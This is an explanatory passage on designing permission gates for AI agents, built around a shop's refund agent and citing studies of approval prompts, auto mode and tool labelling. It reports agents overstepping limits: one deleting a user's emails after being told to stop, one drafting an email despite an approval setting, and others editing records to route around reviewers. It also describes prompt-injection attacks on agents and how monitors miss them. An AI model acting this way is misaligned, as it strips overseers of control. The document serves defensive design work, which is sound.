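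Irreversible actions may be fairly rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through its public interface and classed 0.8% as apparently irreversible. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls one at a time and could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. The share of irreversible calls would be much higher for the shop, because two of the three calls in the kettle refund are hard to reverse.

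### A delayed email, a secret and a backup

The gate should evaluate a tool call by everything that will follow if nobody steps in. Suppose the agent saves a draft email at two o'clock and schedules it to send at five. The clerk can delete the draft before then, but otherwise the email goes out at five without another tool call, so the gate has nothing to intercept.

Classifying an action requires reading the tool call's arguments as well as the tool's name. Waghmare and Sufi start from the broadest effect a tool can have and assign a lower-risk class only when the arguments match a narrowly defined safe form. For a tool that can either save a draft or send it, the safe form might be an explicitly empty sending time. They advise against rules that only look for dangerous words. For instance, a database command that begins with `SELECT` normally just reads data, but it can call a function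 that changes something.

Reading can also have consequences, because anything the agent reads, such as a customer's bank details, can end up in a later reply. Millstone and colleagues point out that this can happen without an attacker. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that the harness can always roll back the agent's context by cutting text out, but rollback in the outside world is only sometimes possible. The shop can therefore contain the bank details until the agent next sends something out, so it can put the check at either the read or the outgoing call.

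Waghmare and Sufi tested the second option with a gate that treats any call that could send data out as irreversible once an agent has read data, unless every destination is on an approved list. They applied it to 2,158 recorded agent runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The gate would have triggered a prompt for that action in all 29 attacks, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes. All 11 extra cases involved fetching web pages, which looks like reading but can leak data because an agent can put private text into the address it requests. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have produced 1,904 prompts, only nine more than the simpler rule. Because the runs were recordings, the test could not show what the agents would have done after being stopped.

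A deletion can be irreversible even when there is a backup. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for true restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed version. If the agent deletes a safety warning from a product page, a backup can restore the text an hour later, but customers who bought the product in the meantime will have done so without seeing the warning.

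Restoring a backup can erase changes made after it was saved. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a person then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the person's edit in all four test files. A program that merged the two versions kept that edit, but it left the file unchanged when both edits touched the same line. Similarly, if the shop restored last night's order database to recover one deleted order, it would lose every order placed since.

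### Labelling tools by their consequences

Choosing which actions to check requires knowing what each tool can do. The shop can label its twelve operations by hand, but some agents connect to hundreds of tools written by strangers. The Model Context Protocol (2026) defines four hints that a server can attach to each of its tools: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool deals with outside systems. A tool with no hints is treated as destructive, able to reach outside systems, and unsafe to call twice. Hints can be false, through carelessness or dishonesty, so the protocol requires client software to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

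Even accurate hints leave things out, such as whether a change can be compensated for and how difficult that would be. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their five classes and compared the results with their own labels. The two differed for 118 of 481 tools. Using the hints instead of the labels, their policy would have let through 20 tools that it would otherwise have stopped to ask about, and stopped 41 that it would otherwise have let through. This doesn't establish which source was wrong, because the labels were drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with an AI assistant's suggestions, only 75 of his ratings matched.

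A language model can also do the labelling. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes tools by the type of action, the sensitivity of the data, and whether the effects stay in the user's own environment. Yan chose four categories that people without technical training could recognise: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. A user sets each category to "allow", "ask" or "never", and most participants in Yan's experiment chose "ask". A separate prototype uses Claude Sonnet 5 to label each tool from its name, description and inputs. When several rules match a call, the strictest one applies.

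Three people independently labelled 120 tools, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100.

| What the model had to get right | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|
| Main type of action | 90.0% |
| Every type of action the tool can take | 69.0% |
| Data sensitivity | 77.8% |
| Whether the effects reach outside | 86.9% |

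Yan also simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. Using the model's labels, the rules let through 14% of the tools they should have stopped and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. Sending low-confidence labels to the user reduced the misses to 11% but increased unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Most of the remaining misses came from labels the model had given with confidence. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels across runs.

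Yan concludes that the labelling is too unreliable to be a security boundary by itself. The test used ordinary tool descriptions, and an attacker could write misleading ones. The model also labels each tool only once, so it can't distinguish a £5 refund from a £5,000 one. For a product with a dozen fixed operations, labelling by hand takes little work and is probably safer.

### Inside an action gate

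Surapani and colleagues call the place where this check happens a policy enforcement point. When the model proposes `issue_refund(4417, £38)`, the gate works through six steps:

1. It intercepts the call before the order service receives it. Every route to the order service has to pass through the gate, or the agent could refund orders without it.
2. It resolves what the call will really do. It looks up the order, the customer, the price and any earlier refunds. It also needs to know about side effects, such as a refund tool that cancels the order as well.
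3. It applies the rules to the resolved action. Millstone and colleagues start every call as refused. A rule written by the data's owner can permit it, and rules for the particular agent can only tighten that decision.
4. It allows the call, refuses it or asks someone. If it asks, it holds the call and sends nothing to the order service. In Millstone and colleagues' design, a held call that receives no answer in time expires into a refusal.
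5. It runs exactly the call that it allowed or that someone approved.
6. It records the call, the rule that applied, the decision, who made it and the result.

Resolving the call is often the hardest of these. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate for a coding agent that evaluates a command's real effect instead of its wording. The gate examines any script the agent writes and then runs, and it treats several commands joined together as one action. Anything the gate can't resolve needs a cautious default, and Waghmare and Sufi put unrecognised calls in their irreversible class.

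Designers disagree about how much to tell the agent after a refusal. Anthropic's gate returns the reason, with an instruction to look for a safer way to do the job. A wrong refusal then does little harm, because the agent can often try something else. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the gate stops the agent and brings in a person. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, the agent receives only an unexplained failure. This helps an honest agent less but reveals less to someone probing the rules.

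### Keeping the gate outside the model

Instructing a model to ask before consequential actions is not a reliable substitute for these checks, because the model may act without asking. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

Millstone and colleagues argue that an instruction of this kind relies on the same model both to interpret untrusted text and to enforce its own limits. An injected email that gets the model to refund order 9021 could also get it to skip confirmation. With a gate outside the model, the email can still change what the model proposes, but the order service won't receive the refund request until the gate releases it.

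The agent's explanations can also influence the gate. Anthropic uses a second model for some decisions and withholds the agent's own messages from it, so that the agent's claims that a user has already agreed to something can't affect the result. It also withholds tool results, which might contain injected text. The second model receives only the user's messages and the proposed calls, so it can't distinguish an order number that came from a search result from one the agent made up.

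### Binding an approval to one action

An approval must cover only the exact request the clerk saw. Suppose the clerk approves a £38 refund on order 4417. If the gate records only "refund approved" and lets the model send the call again, the model could change the amount to £95.

Online payments have followed this principle for years. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, part of the European rules on payment services, requires "dynamic linking". The payer must see the amount and the payee, and changing either one invalidates the authentication code.

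A gate can do the same with a digest, a short code computed from the full text of a request. Changing £38 to £95 produces a different digest, so the old approval no longer matches. Millstone and colleagues describe, but did not evaluate, a production system that ties each approval to the request's digest, the person who decided and the policy version. The gate then sends its own stored copy of the request, which the model cannot edit.

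The stored copy of a held request must include everything that affects the result. The public prototype saves the request's body but not the parameters in its web address. If the order service read the refund amount from the address, approving that copy would not prevent the amount from changing. This omission does no harm in the prototype because it never sends held requests.

An approval should also work only once. If the connection drops after the order service has paid but before it replies, a retry could pay the customer twice. The gate can attach a unique reference so that the order service recognises the repeat. The gate should also check the refund total again just before sending the call. A colleague may have refunded the kettle by hand while the agent's request was waiting, which would make the approved call wrong even though the call itself hasn't changed.

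People and models can also apply an approval too broadly. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its second model had allowed and found that the model had usually identified the danger but treated the user's agreement to something similar as consent.

### When a check pays for itself

Let $p$ be the probability that a proposed action is wrong and $L$ the loss if a wrong one runs. Let $r$ be the share of wrong actions that a check catches and $c$ the cost of one check, including the reviewer's time and the delay. Without a check, the expected loss per action is $pL$. With one, a share $1-r$ of the wrong actions still gets through and the shop pays $c$ every time. The check pays when

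$$(1-r)\,pL + c < pL, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad r\,p\,L > c.$$

The threshold is therefore a loss of $c/(rp)$. If 1% of refunds are wrong, a check catches 90% of those and each check costs £2, the threshold is £2 / (0.9 × 0.01), or about £222. Checking the £38 kettle refund would prevent an average loss of 34p, while checking a £300 refund would prevent £2.70. The policy for ticket 881 caps refunds at £100, which is below the threshold, so with these figures the shop would never check a refund made under it.

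The formula leaves out the cost of correct refunds that the reviewer refuses. If the reviewer refuses 2% of correct refunds and each refusal costs $10 to sort out, the threshold rises to about $244.

The result depends heavily on $p$, which the shop is unlikely to know well.

| Share of refunds that are wrong | Loss above which a $2 check pays |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2,222 |
| 1% | $222 |
| 5% | $44 |
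| 10% | $22 |

The overreach rates from AuthorizationBench are poor estimates of $p$ because its tasks were designed to tempt agents. The shop's own records are better, but they take time to build up. If clerks checked 300 refunds and found no errors, the true error rate could still be 1%, since at that rate about one in twenty samples of 300 would contain no errors.

Underestimating $p$ can cost far more than overestimating it. Suppose an action could lose the shop $2,000. If the shop believes $p$ is 0.05%, it will not check the action. If $p$ is actually 1%, skipping the check costs the shop $16 per action on average. If the shop instead believes $p$ is 1% when it is actually 0.05%, it checks unnecessarily, which costs only $1.10 per action on average. The shop should therefore lean towards checking when the possible loss is large and the error rate is uncertain.

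Attackers can change $p$ as well. If they learn that refunds under $222 go through unchecked, they will ask for $221. The value of $r$ can change too, because a reviewer who sees too many requests may stop reading them. The formula also treats each action separately, so it misses many small refunds that add up.

Some losses are hard to price. If the agent emails one customer's medical complaint to another, the shop might lose a sale, but the first customer bears most of the harm. A shop that counted only its own losses in $L$ would check too few actions. Averages are also a poor guide to a rare mistake that could close the business, because the shop may not survive long enough for later savings to make up for the loss. It makes more sense to always check actions like these and use the formula for those that risk routine amounts of money.

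### Previews, delays, undo and staged limits

Besides asking someone and waiting for an answer, a product can help prevent a loss by showing a preview of an action's result before it happens. The clerk might see "£38 to the card used for order 4417" along with the text of the email, and approve both at once. That reduces $c$, because she doesn't have to work out what a technical request means or answer two prompts. The gate should build the preview from the resolved call, since the model's summary could be wrong in the same way as the action.

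A delay lets the action go ahead unless someone objects. The shop could hold each email for ten minutes and show the clerk a cancel button. If the clerk does nothing, the email is sent, whereas a call held at a gate is refused if nobody responds in time. A delay requires little attention, but it catches only mistakes that someone notices before it ends. It suits the apology to the customer better than a £5,000 refund on a Sunday night, when nobody may be there to cancel it.

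Undo reduces $L$ but doesn't catch more errors. If the agent changes a delivery address and the harness keeps the old one, a mistake takes a few minutes to fix until the parcel leaves. Waghmare and Sufi require the system to confirm, before the action runs, that it has saved the earlier state, and to use the stricter class if the save fails. Anthropic lets its coding agent edit files inside the user's project without consulting the second model, because version control keeps a history of the changes. Undo helps less with other work. In Waghmare and Sufi's harmless recorded runs, saving a copy first removed only one of the 1,904 prompts, because it applied only to text added to private files.

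A staged limit restricts how much a mistake can affect at first. The shop could try new shipping rates in one region before using them everywhere. It could also check every refund for the first few weeks, which would give it an estimate of $p$. If 5% were wrong, it could then let refunds up to £44 run, ask about those between £44 and £100, and refuse anything larger.

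## Who decides at the check: a person, a standing rule or a second model

When a gate stops a £300 refund, someone or something has to decide whether to send it on to the order service. The clerk could read the request and approve it. A rule the shop wrote earlier could decide without her. A second language model could compare the refund with what she asked for. The choice affects how much time and money each check takes and how many wrong actions it catches.

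### Proposals and products

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let individual users limit an agent. It records how a user states a limit, how the system turns it into a rule, and what enforces the rule while the agent works.

Depending on the system, users write a rule as a sentence in ordinary language or pick from options such as "always", "once" and "never". In one system, they can write a program. Some systems apply the user's choice exactly. Others have a language model translate it, or predict the rule from the request without asking. To enforce the rule, a system may use ordinary code, a model that judges each action, or a prompt to the user.

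Michael and Roesner found three recurring aims across the 21 systems: little work for the user (12 systems), rules with a precise formal meaning (11), and enforcement that gives the same answer every time (12). No system fully achieves all three. Progent and MiniScope, for instance, combine formal rules with predictable enforcement but are not among the systems that save the user work.

In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. These tended towards the extremes of frequent prompts or automatic review that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking.

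Users could also be mistaken about who was deciding. Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking for approval, even though its "Needs approval" setting was on. When Michael and Roesner asked why, it claimed to have inferred permission from their request. OpenAI's Codex was clearer because it had an explicit switch for automatic review, which was off by default. The switch covered every tool in a session, so a user could not have a model review file edits while approving emails personally.

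### Approval prompts and fatigue

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Careful reviewers would also approve 97% if that share of the proposed commands were fine, so the rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Testing whether they notice bad commands requires showing them some that are known to be bad.

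Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, its system for having a second model review the agent's actions, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The published counts divide the commands into four groups:

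| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone.

Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%. Approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests closely after seeing many of them, is a likely reason for the drop. But even early on, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command, so fatigue explains only part of the problem.

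The testers had less to lose than developers at work, because the code wasn't theirs and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic was also testing its own product. The comparison involved only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how many safe ones the testers or auto mode would have stopped.

A reviewer who misses most errors makes checking much less worthwhile. With a 1% error rate, £2 per check and a clerk who catches 90% of wrong refunds, the shop's threshold for checking was a loss of about £222. If the clerk caught only 13.6%, as the testers did, the threshold in pounds would be

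$$\frac{2}{0.136 \times 0.01} \approx 1{,}471.$$

At the 5% testers managed late in a session, it would be £4,000. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody measured clerks or refunds. A clerk who sees the kettle's price beside the proposed amount might catch far more than a tester reading a line of code.

The shop can save her attention by asking less often. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer permission prompts in Claude Code with sandboxing, which limits what a command can damage.

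The shop can also ask the clerk to approve a plan instead of each action. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its prompts for individual actions. They may reject many of those plans over preferences and not safety, but the difference suggests that people give plans more thought. The clerk might look harder at a plan to refund £38 and email the customer than at two separate requests. The gate would then have to check that each call matched the plan she approved.

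### Auto mode, step by step

In auto mode, a second model takes the user's place at most of these prompts. When the agent proposes a tool call, Anthropic's system handles it as follows:

1. It allows tools that can only read, such as file search, and calls that match the user's own narrow rules. It ignores saved rules that are broad enough to let almost any command through.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder.
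3. It sends everything else to the reviewing model. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, new sub-agents and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.
4. The reviewer first answers yes or no without any reasoning, under an instruction to block if in doubt. If it decides to allow the call, the call runs.
5. If it decides to block the call, it looks at the same material again and reasons through it before giving a final answer.
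6. If the final answer is still to block, the agent receives the reason and can try another way, until repeated refusals bring in the user. If the agent is running without a user present, the system ends the run instead.

The quick first answer keeps the cost down, because most calls never need the slower second stage.

The reviewer works from a list of more than twenty kinds of action to block, including destroying or leaking data, weakening security, running code from untrusted sources and interfering with other people's work. A shorter list of exceptions covers routine steps, such as installing a package that the project already lists.

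The reviewer then checks whether the user asked for the action, and treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. "Clean up my branches", for example, does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. Anthropic has since added actions that the reviewer should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. To take any of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

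The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that neither the agent nor hostile text can sway it. When Anthropic added the agent's explanations and the results of its calls, the reviewer became worse at judging overreach. When given only the tool calls, the reviewer had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

A reviewer like this would depend on the clerk's wording. It could match "refund the kettle on order 4417" to the proposed refund, but it could not tell whether 4417 was the right order if the clerk typed "refund the customer who wrote in this morning".

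Sub-agents need separate treatment because the main agent's instructions take the place of a user's request, so any task a sub-agent is given can look authorised. Anthropic's reviewer therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over and can refuse it. When the sub-agent finishes, the reviewer reads the record of its actions and, if there is a problem, adds a warning to the results but does not discard them.

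### Anthropic's results

Anthropic measured the reviewer's false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and its misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached.

| | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reviews only the calls that the first stage blocked, so it can correct false alarms but cannot catch calls the first stage missed. It removed about 95% of the false alarms but also let more overreaching calls through.

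With only 52 cases, the miss rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

The reviewer missed 17% of these cases and 11% of the commands in the tester study. The two samples are too different for a close comparison, but the gap makes sense because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while real overreach often looks like a reasonable attempt to solve the user's problem.

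Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This matches the pattern in the staged test, but users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and those who approve actions by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

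Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid Claude Code plans from 14 August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes it as the built-in default on every plan from version 2.1.283. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would do the same in most other Claude apps on three of its plans. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

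The developer and blogger Simon Willison broadly supports the change. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he accepts that approval fatigue is real and considers auto mode better than constant prompts. But he notes that it would have allowed 11% of the planted commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of how well it resists prompt injection. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, attackers still got some actions past the reviewer after the company had strengthened it.

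### An outside test

Ji and colleagues tested auto mode independently in April 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts in which a user makes an ordinary request but may leave its limits vague. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a shared computing cluster where other people's jobs have similar names. For each prompt, a fixed rule determines which jobs, files or services the agent may touch.

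The agents attempted 253 actions that changed something, 142 of which were unsafe. Auto mode let through 115 of the unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

Part of the problem was that many actions never reached the reviewer. The agents made 93 of the changes by editing files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without review, and 51 of these edits were unsafe. The simulated services kept their records in project files, so an agent that couldn't find the command for deleting an item sometimes edited the record instead. It did this because the editing tool was available, not to evade the reviewer.

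The shop would have the same gap if it kept its refund queue in a file the agent could edit, because the agent could add a refund to the file without triggering the gate on the refund tool. The shop could close the gap by keeping the queue somewhere the agent can't edit.

The reviewer also did badly on the 160 actions that reached it, missing 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocking 31.9% of the safe ones. Whether an agent may cancel a job depends on who owns the job, and that information is in a tool result that the agent receives but the reviewer does not.

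The reviewer became stricter when the stakes were higher, but not much more accurate. When Ji and colleagues moved the tasks from low-impact to high-impact systems, misses fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but false alarms rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Overall, agents completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks at all.

These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They warn against comparing their miss rate with the 17% from real cases. They used another model to judge the actions, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. Anthropic has changed auto mode since April, and nobody has published a repeat of the test.

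For a designer, the gap between the two sets of results still matters, because it shows how much a reviewer's usefulness depends on the job. Suppose the shop's agent proposes 1,000 refunds, of which 10 are wrong:

| Source of the error rates | Wrong refunds stopped | Correct refunds blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's real cases and employee traffic | About 8 of 10 | About 4 of 990 |
| AmPermBench, for actions the reviewer saw | About 3 of 10 | About 316 of 990 |

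About two-thirds of the refusals in the first row are right, compared with about one in a hundred in the second. Neither set of rates comes from refund requests, so the shop would need to test the reviewer on its own requests before relying on it.

### Judging a command by what it does

A reviewer may also lack information about what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a common pair of commands for deleting old build files and building a program again. A file called the Makefile determines what the first command deletes. In one project it removes only files that the build can recreate, while in another it also removes the source code. A reviewer that reads only the commands cannot tell whether they will delete source code.

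Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a copy of the agent's sandbox, runs the command in the original with the network switched off, and records the files the command reads and changes and any connections it attempts. A second model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the second model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and sends the agent the reason.

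The researchers compared Caper with six existing systems, including auto mode, on two benchmarks. On 682 development tasks where a careless approach would do harm, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for the others. The second benchmark has 102 tasks in which a tool does more damage than its name suggests. Each has a safe twin, with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with the existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins.

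Caper's advantage on the second benchmark is unsurprising, since Wu and colleagues designed that benchmark around effects that the command's text does not reveal. They ran each task only once. They also gave auto mode a different reviewing model from the one Anthropic uses, so the comparison does not test the product Anthropic sells.

The method also depends on being able to undo the command's effects. Caper can restore a deleted file in its sandbox, but it could not test a refund by issuing one. The nearest equivalent for the shop would be a preview in which the order service calculates the result without moving any money.

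### Rules that users write in advance

A standing rule could spare people the repeated prompts while leaving them in charge. Yan designed four categories for this purpose, which let users answer "allow", "ask" or "never" to whole kinds of action. Yan tested them in August 2026 with 113 people who had no professional software background.

Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through 18 scripted actions on the day before a trip. The assistant needed 11 of these for its assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

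Yan compared three arrangements. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed actions that seemed to fit the task and sent the rest to the participant. In the third, participants set a rule for each of the four categories before the day began.

| Arrangement | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
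| A model decides, and asks a person if unsure | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The person's own rules decide | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than deciding every action and 14.5 points less than the model, but only the first gap remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting the rules.

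Of the 140 rules participants set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the agent proposes an action, and participants approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically.

Some of this caution about firm rules was reasonable, because a category could include both wanted and unwanted actions. A ban on spending money would have blocked the unwanted lounge pass but also the ride to the airport. A ban on reading private information would have blocked only unwanted actions, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category too. They could not have known in advance which actions would come up.

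It is harder to explain why people with rules approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40.3% among those who decided every action. Some cautious people had chosen "never" and so received no prompt, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But this can't fully explain the difference, because the group also blocked less overreach overall, even counting automatic refusals. Perhaps people who had already set rules felt better protected and looked less closely. Yan's data are not enough to tell, and the three groups reported feeling about equally in control.

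The study was a short simulation with no real money or private data at stake. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rules group after the initial random assignment, although an analysis without them gave similar results. More specific rules, like those in the shop's policy for ticket 881, might have worked better.

Yan suggests that a system could help users set narrower rules by tracking what they approve. If someone repeatedly approved messages to one colleague, the system could propose a rule allowing messages to that colleague and keep asking about everyone else. Users would also need a way to change or withdraw a permission later. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly allow this.

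### Why people did better in one study than the other

In Yan's study, people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The studies gave people very different jobs, so the two results may be compatible.

| | Anthropic's study | Yan's study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Paid testers in a coding study | People without professional software backgrounds |
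| Main job | Coding work | Supervising an assistant |
| Unwanted actions | One planted command per session | Seven of 18 actions |
| Presentation | A technical command | A sentence in plain language |
| When the model objected | It blocked the command | It asked the participant |

Yan's participants were told to supervise, and more than a third of what they saw was unwanted. Anthropic's testers had other work to finish and saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The testers' situation is probably closer to that of a clerk who has other work besides checking refunds, most of which are correct. The plain-language descriptions in Yan's study may also have helped, though neither study tested that separately.

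The kinds of action differed too. In the group that decided every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked it to do. This counted as overreach, but overreach can be harmless, and many people might welcome such a call. It's harder to see why a tester would welcome a clearly dangerous command.

The studies also differ on how much a second model helps, because only Anthropic's could refuse an action by itself. Yan's model sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, who then approved 46.1% of them. If a model flags a share $m$ of the wrong actions and a person refuses a share $h$ of those, the check as a whole catches

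$$r = m \times h.$$

In Yan's study, $m$ was 1 and $h$ was 0.539, so even a model that missed nothing could not raise the share above 53.9%. In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked 937 commands by itself. If it had instead passed each one to the same tester, and the testers had answered as before, they would have stopped only 137. People might pay more attention to a rare warning than to one prompt among fifty, but neither study measured this.

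### Dividing the decisions in the shop

The shop can assign different decisions to different reviewers. A rule suits questions that the shop's records can answer, such as whether order 4417 belongs to the customer on the ticket or whether a colleague has already refunded it. The rule gives the same answer at any time of day, and it can look up facts that a reviewer like auto mode's never receives.

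A second model is better suited to questions that depend on language. If the clerk asks for a draft apology and the agent proposes sending one, no database records the difference, but a model can compare her request with the proposed tool call. It could also flag an email that promises free delivery for life. If the model rejects a call, the rejection should usually stand and the agent should try again, because a busy clerk who had to review every objection would go back to approving calls by reflex.

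In the remaining cases, the shop has a choice to make. Suppose the agent proposes a £95 refund for the £38 kettle because the leak also ruined a tablecloth. The records show that the amount exceeds the price, and a model can confirm that the customer mentioned the tablecloth, but a manager has to decide whether the shop should pay for it. She is more likely to read such requests properly if she gets two a day, with the price and the customer's explanation beside the amount, than if she also approves every routine refund.

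The shop would still need to know how many wrong refunds she catches. It could find out much as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing her a made-up request that is clearly wrong and that the gate would never send. If she approved most of them, her approval would be adding little protection, and the shop could lower the limit on what the agent may refund.

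## Permissions that are harmless alone and harmful together

The checks described so far apply to one permission or one call at a time. Suppose a reviewer assesses the support agent's permissions the same way. Reading an order changes nothing, so she approves it. Answering customers is the agent's job, so she also approves reading the support mailbox and sending email. An outsider then sends the shop an email containing a prompt injection. The agent reads the email, looks up other customers' orders and sends them to the outsider, using only permissions the reviewer approved.

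Removing any one of the three permissions would have prevented this leak. The agent received the outsider's text through the mailbox, got the private data from the orders, and sent it out by email. A reviewer who checks permissions line by line never considers such combinations, and there are many. Twelve operations form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

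*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gave this combination its best-known name. The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could control, and a means of external communication that could carry the data out. Willison warns users about combining tools that together supply all three. Even if each tool works as its maker intended, a user can create the trifecta by connecting a mailbox to an agent that already reads orders.

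Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Under the rule, as worded in Conffab's 2025 repost, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session. The rule is meant to apply until researchers can make agents reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| What comes in | Content an attacker could control | Untrustworthy inputs |
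| What the agent can reach | Private data | Sensitive systems or private data |
| What the agent can do | Communicate externally in a way that could steal data | Change state or communicate externally |

The Rule of Two covers more kinds of harm than the trifecta. If instructions injected into an email lead the agent to refund order 9021, the shop loses money but no data leaves, so the trifecta doesn't describe the attack. The Rule of Two does, because the agent reads a stranger's text, reaches the payment system and changes something there.

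The rule makes an exception for agents that need all three properties, but they should work under supervision, such as a person approving their actions (Blockchain.News, *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*).

An agent with only two of the properties can still cause trouble. For example, an agent that reads complaints and sends replies, but has no access to private data, could promise a stranger free delivery for life. The diagram in Conffab's repost labels every pair "Safe", but the rule's text describes it only as a way to avoid the most serious consequences of injection.

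The words "within a session" also leave a gap. The shop could use one session to read complaints and save summaries, and another to read the summaries, open orders and send email. The second session never reads the mailbox, but a summary of a stranger's email can contain the stranger's instructions. The shop has to treat the summaries as untrusted even though they come from its own database.

### Useful products often need all three

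Bowley argues in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people don't yet appreciate how much the trifecta restricts what agents can be used for. Meta's example of an imaginary Email-Bot supports him. The bot reads new messages from various senders, searches the existing inbox for context and sends replies. Together, these jobs give it all three properties, and an email assistant that lacked one of them would be much less useful.

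The kettle refund also needs all three, because the complaint comes from a stranger, the order is private, and the agent has to pay the customer and write to her. Under the Rule of Two, a clerk would have to supervise every such ticket, which would take up much of the time the agent was meant to save. The supervision may also catch little, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts.

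Narrower permissions can reduce the danger without removing any of the three parts. Under the policy for ticket 881, the agent can read only this customer's orders and write only to her. If the shop also limits mailbox searches to her messages, a hostile email from her could at most make the agent send her own information back to her. Both rules count kinds of access, so they treat this agent the same as one that could send the whole mailbox to anyone.

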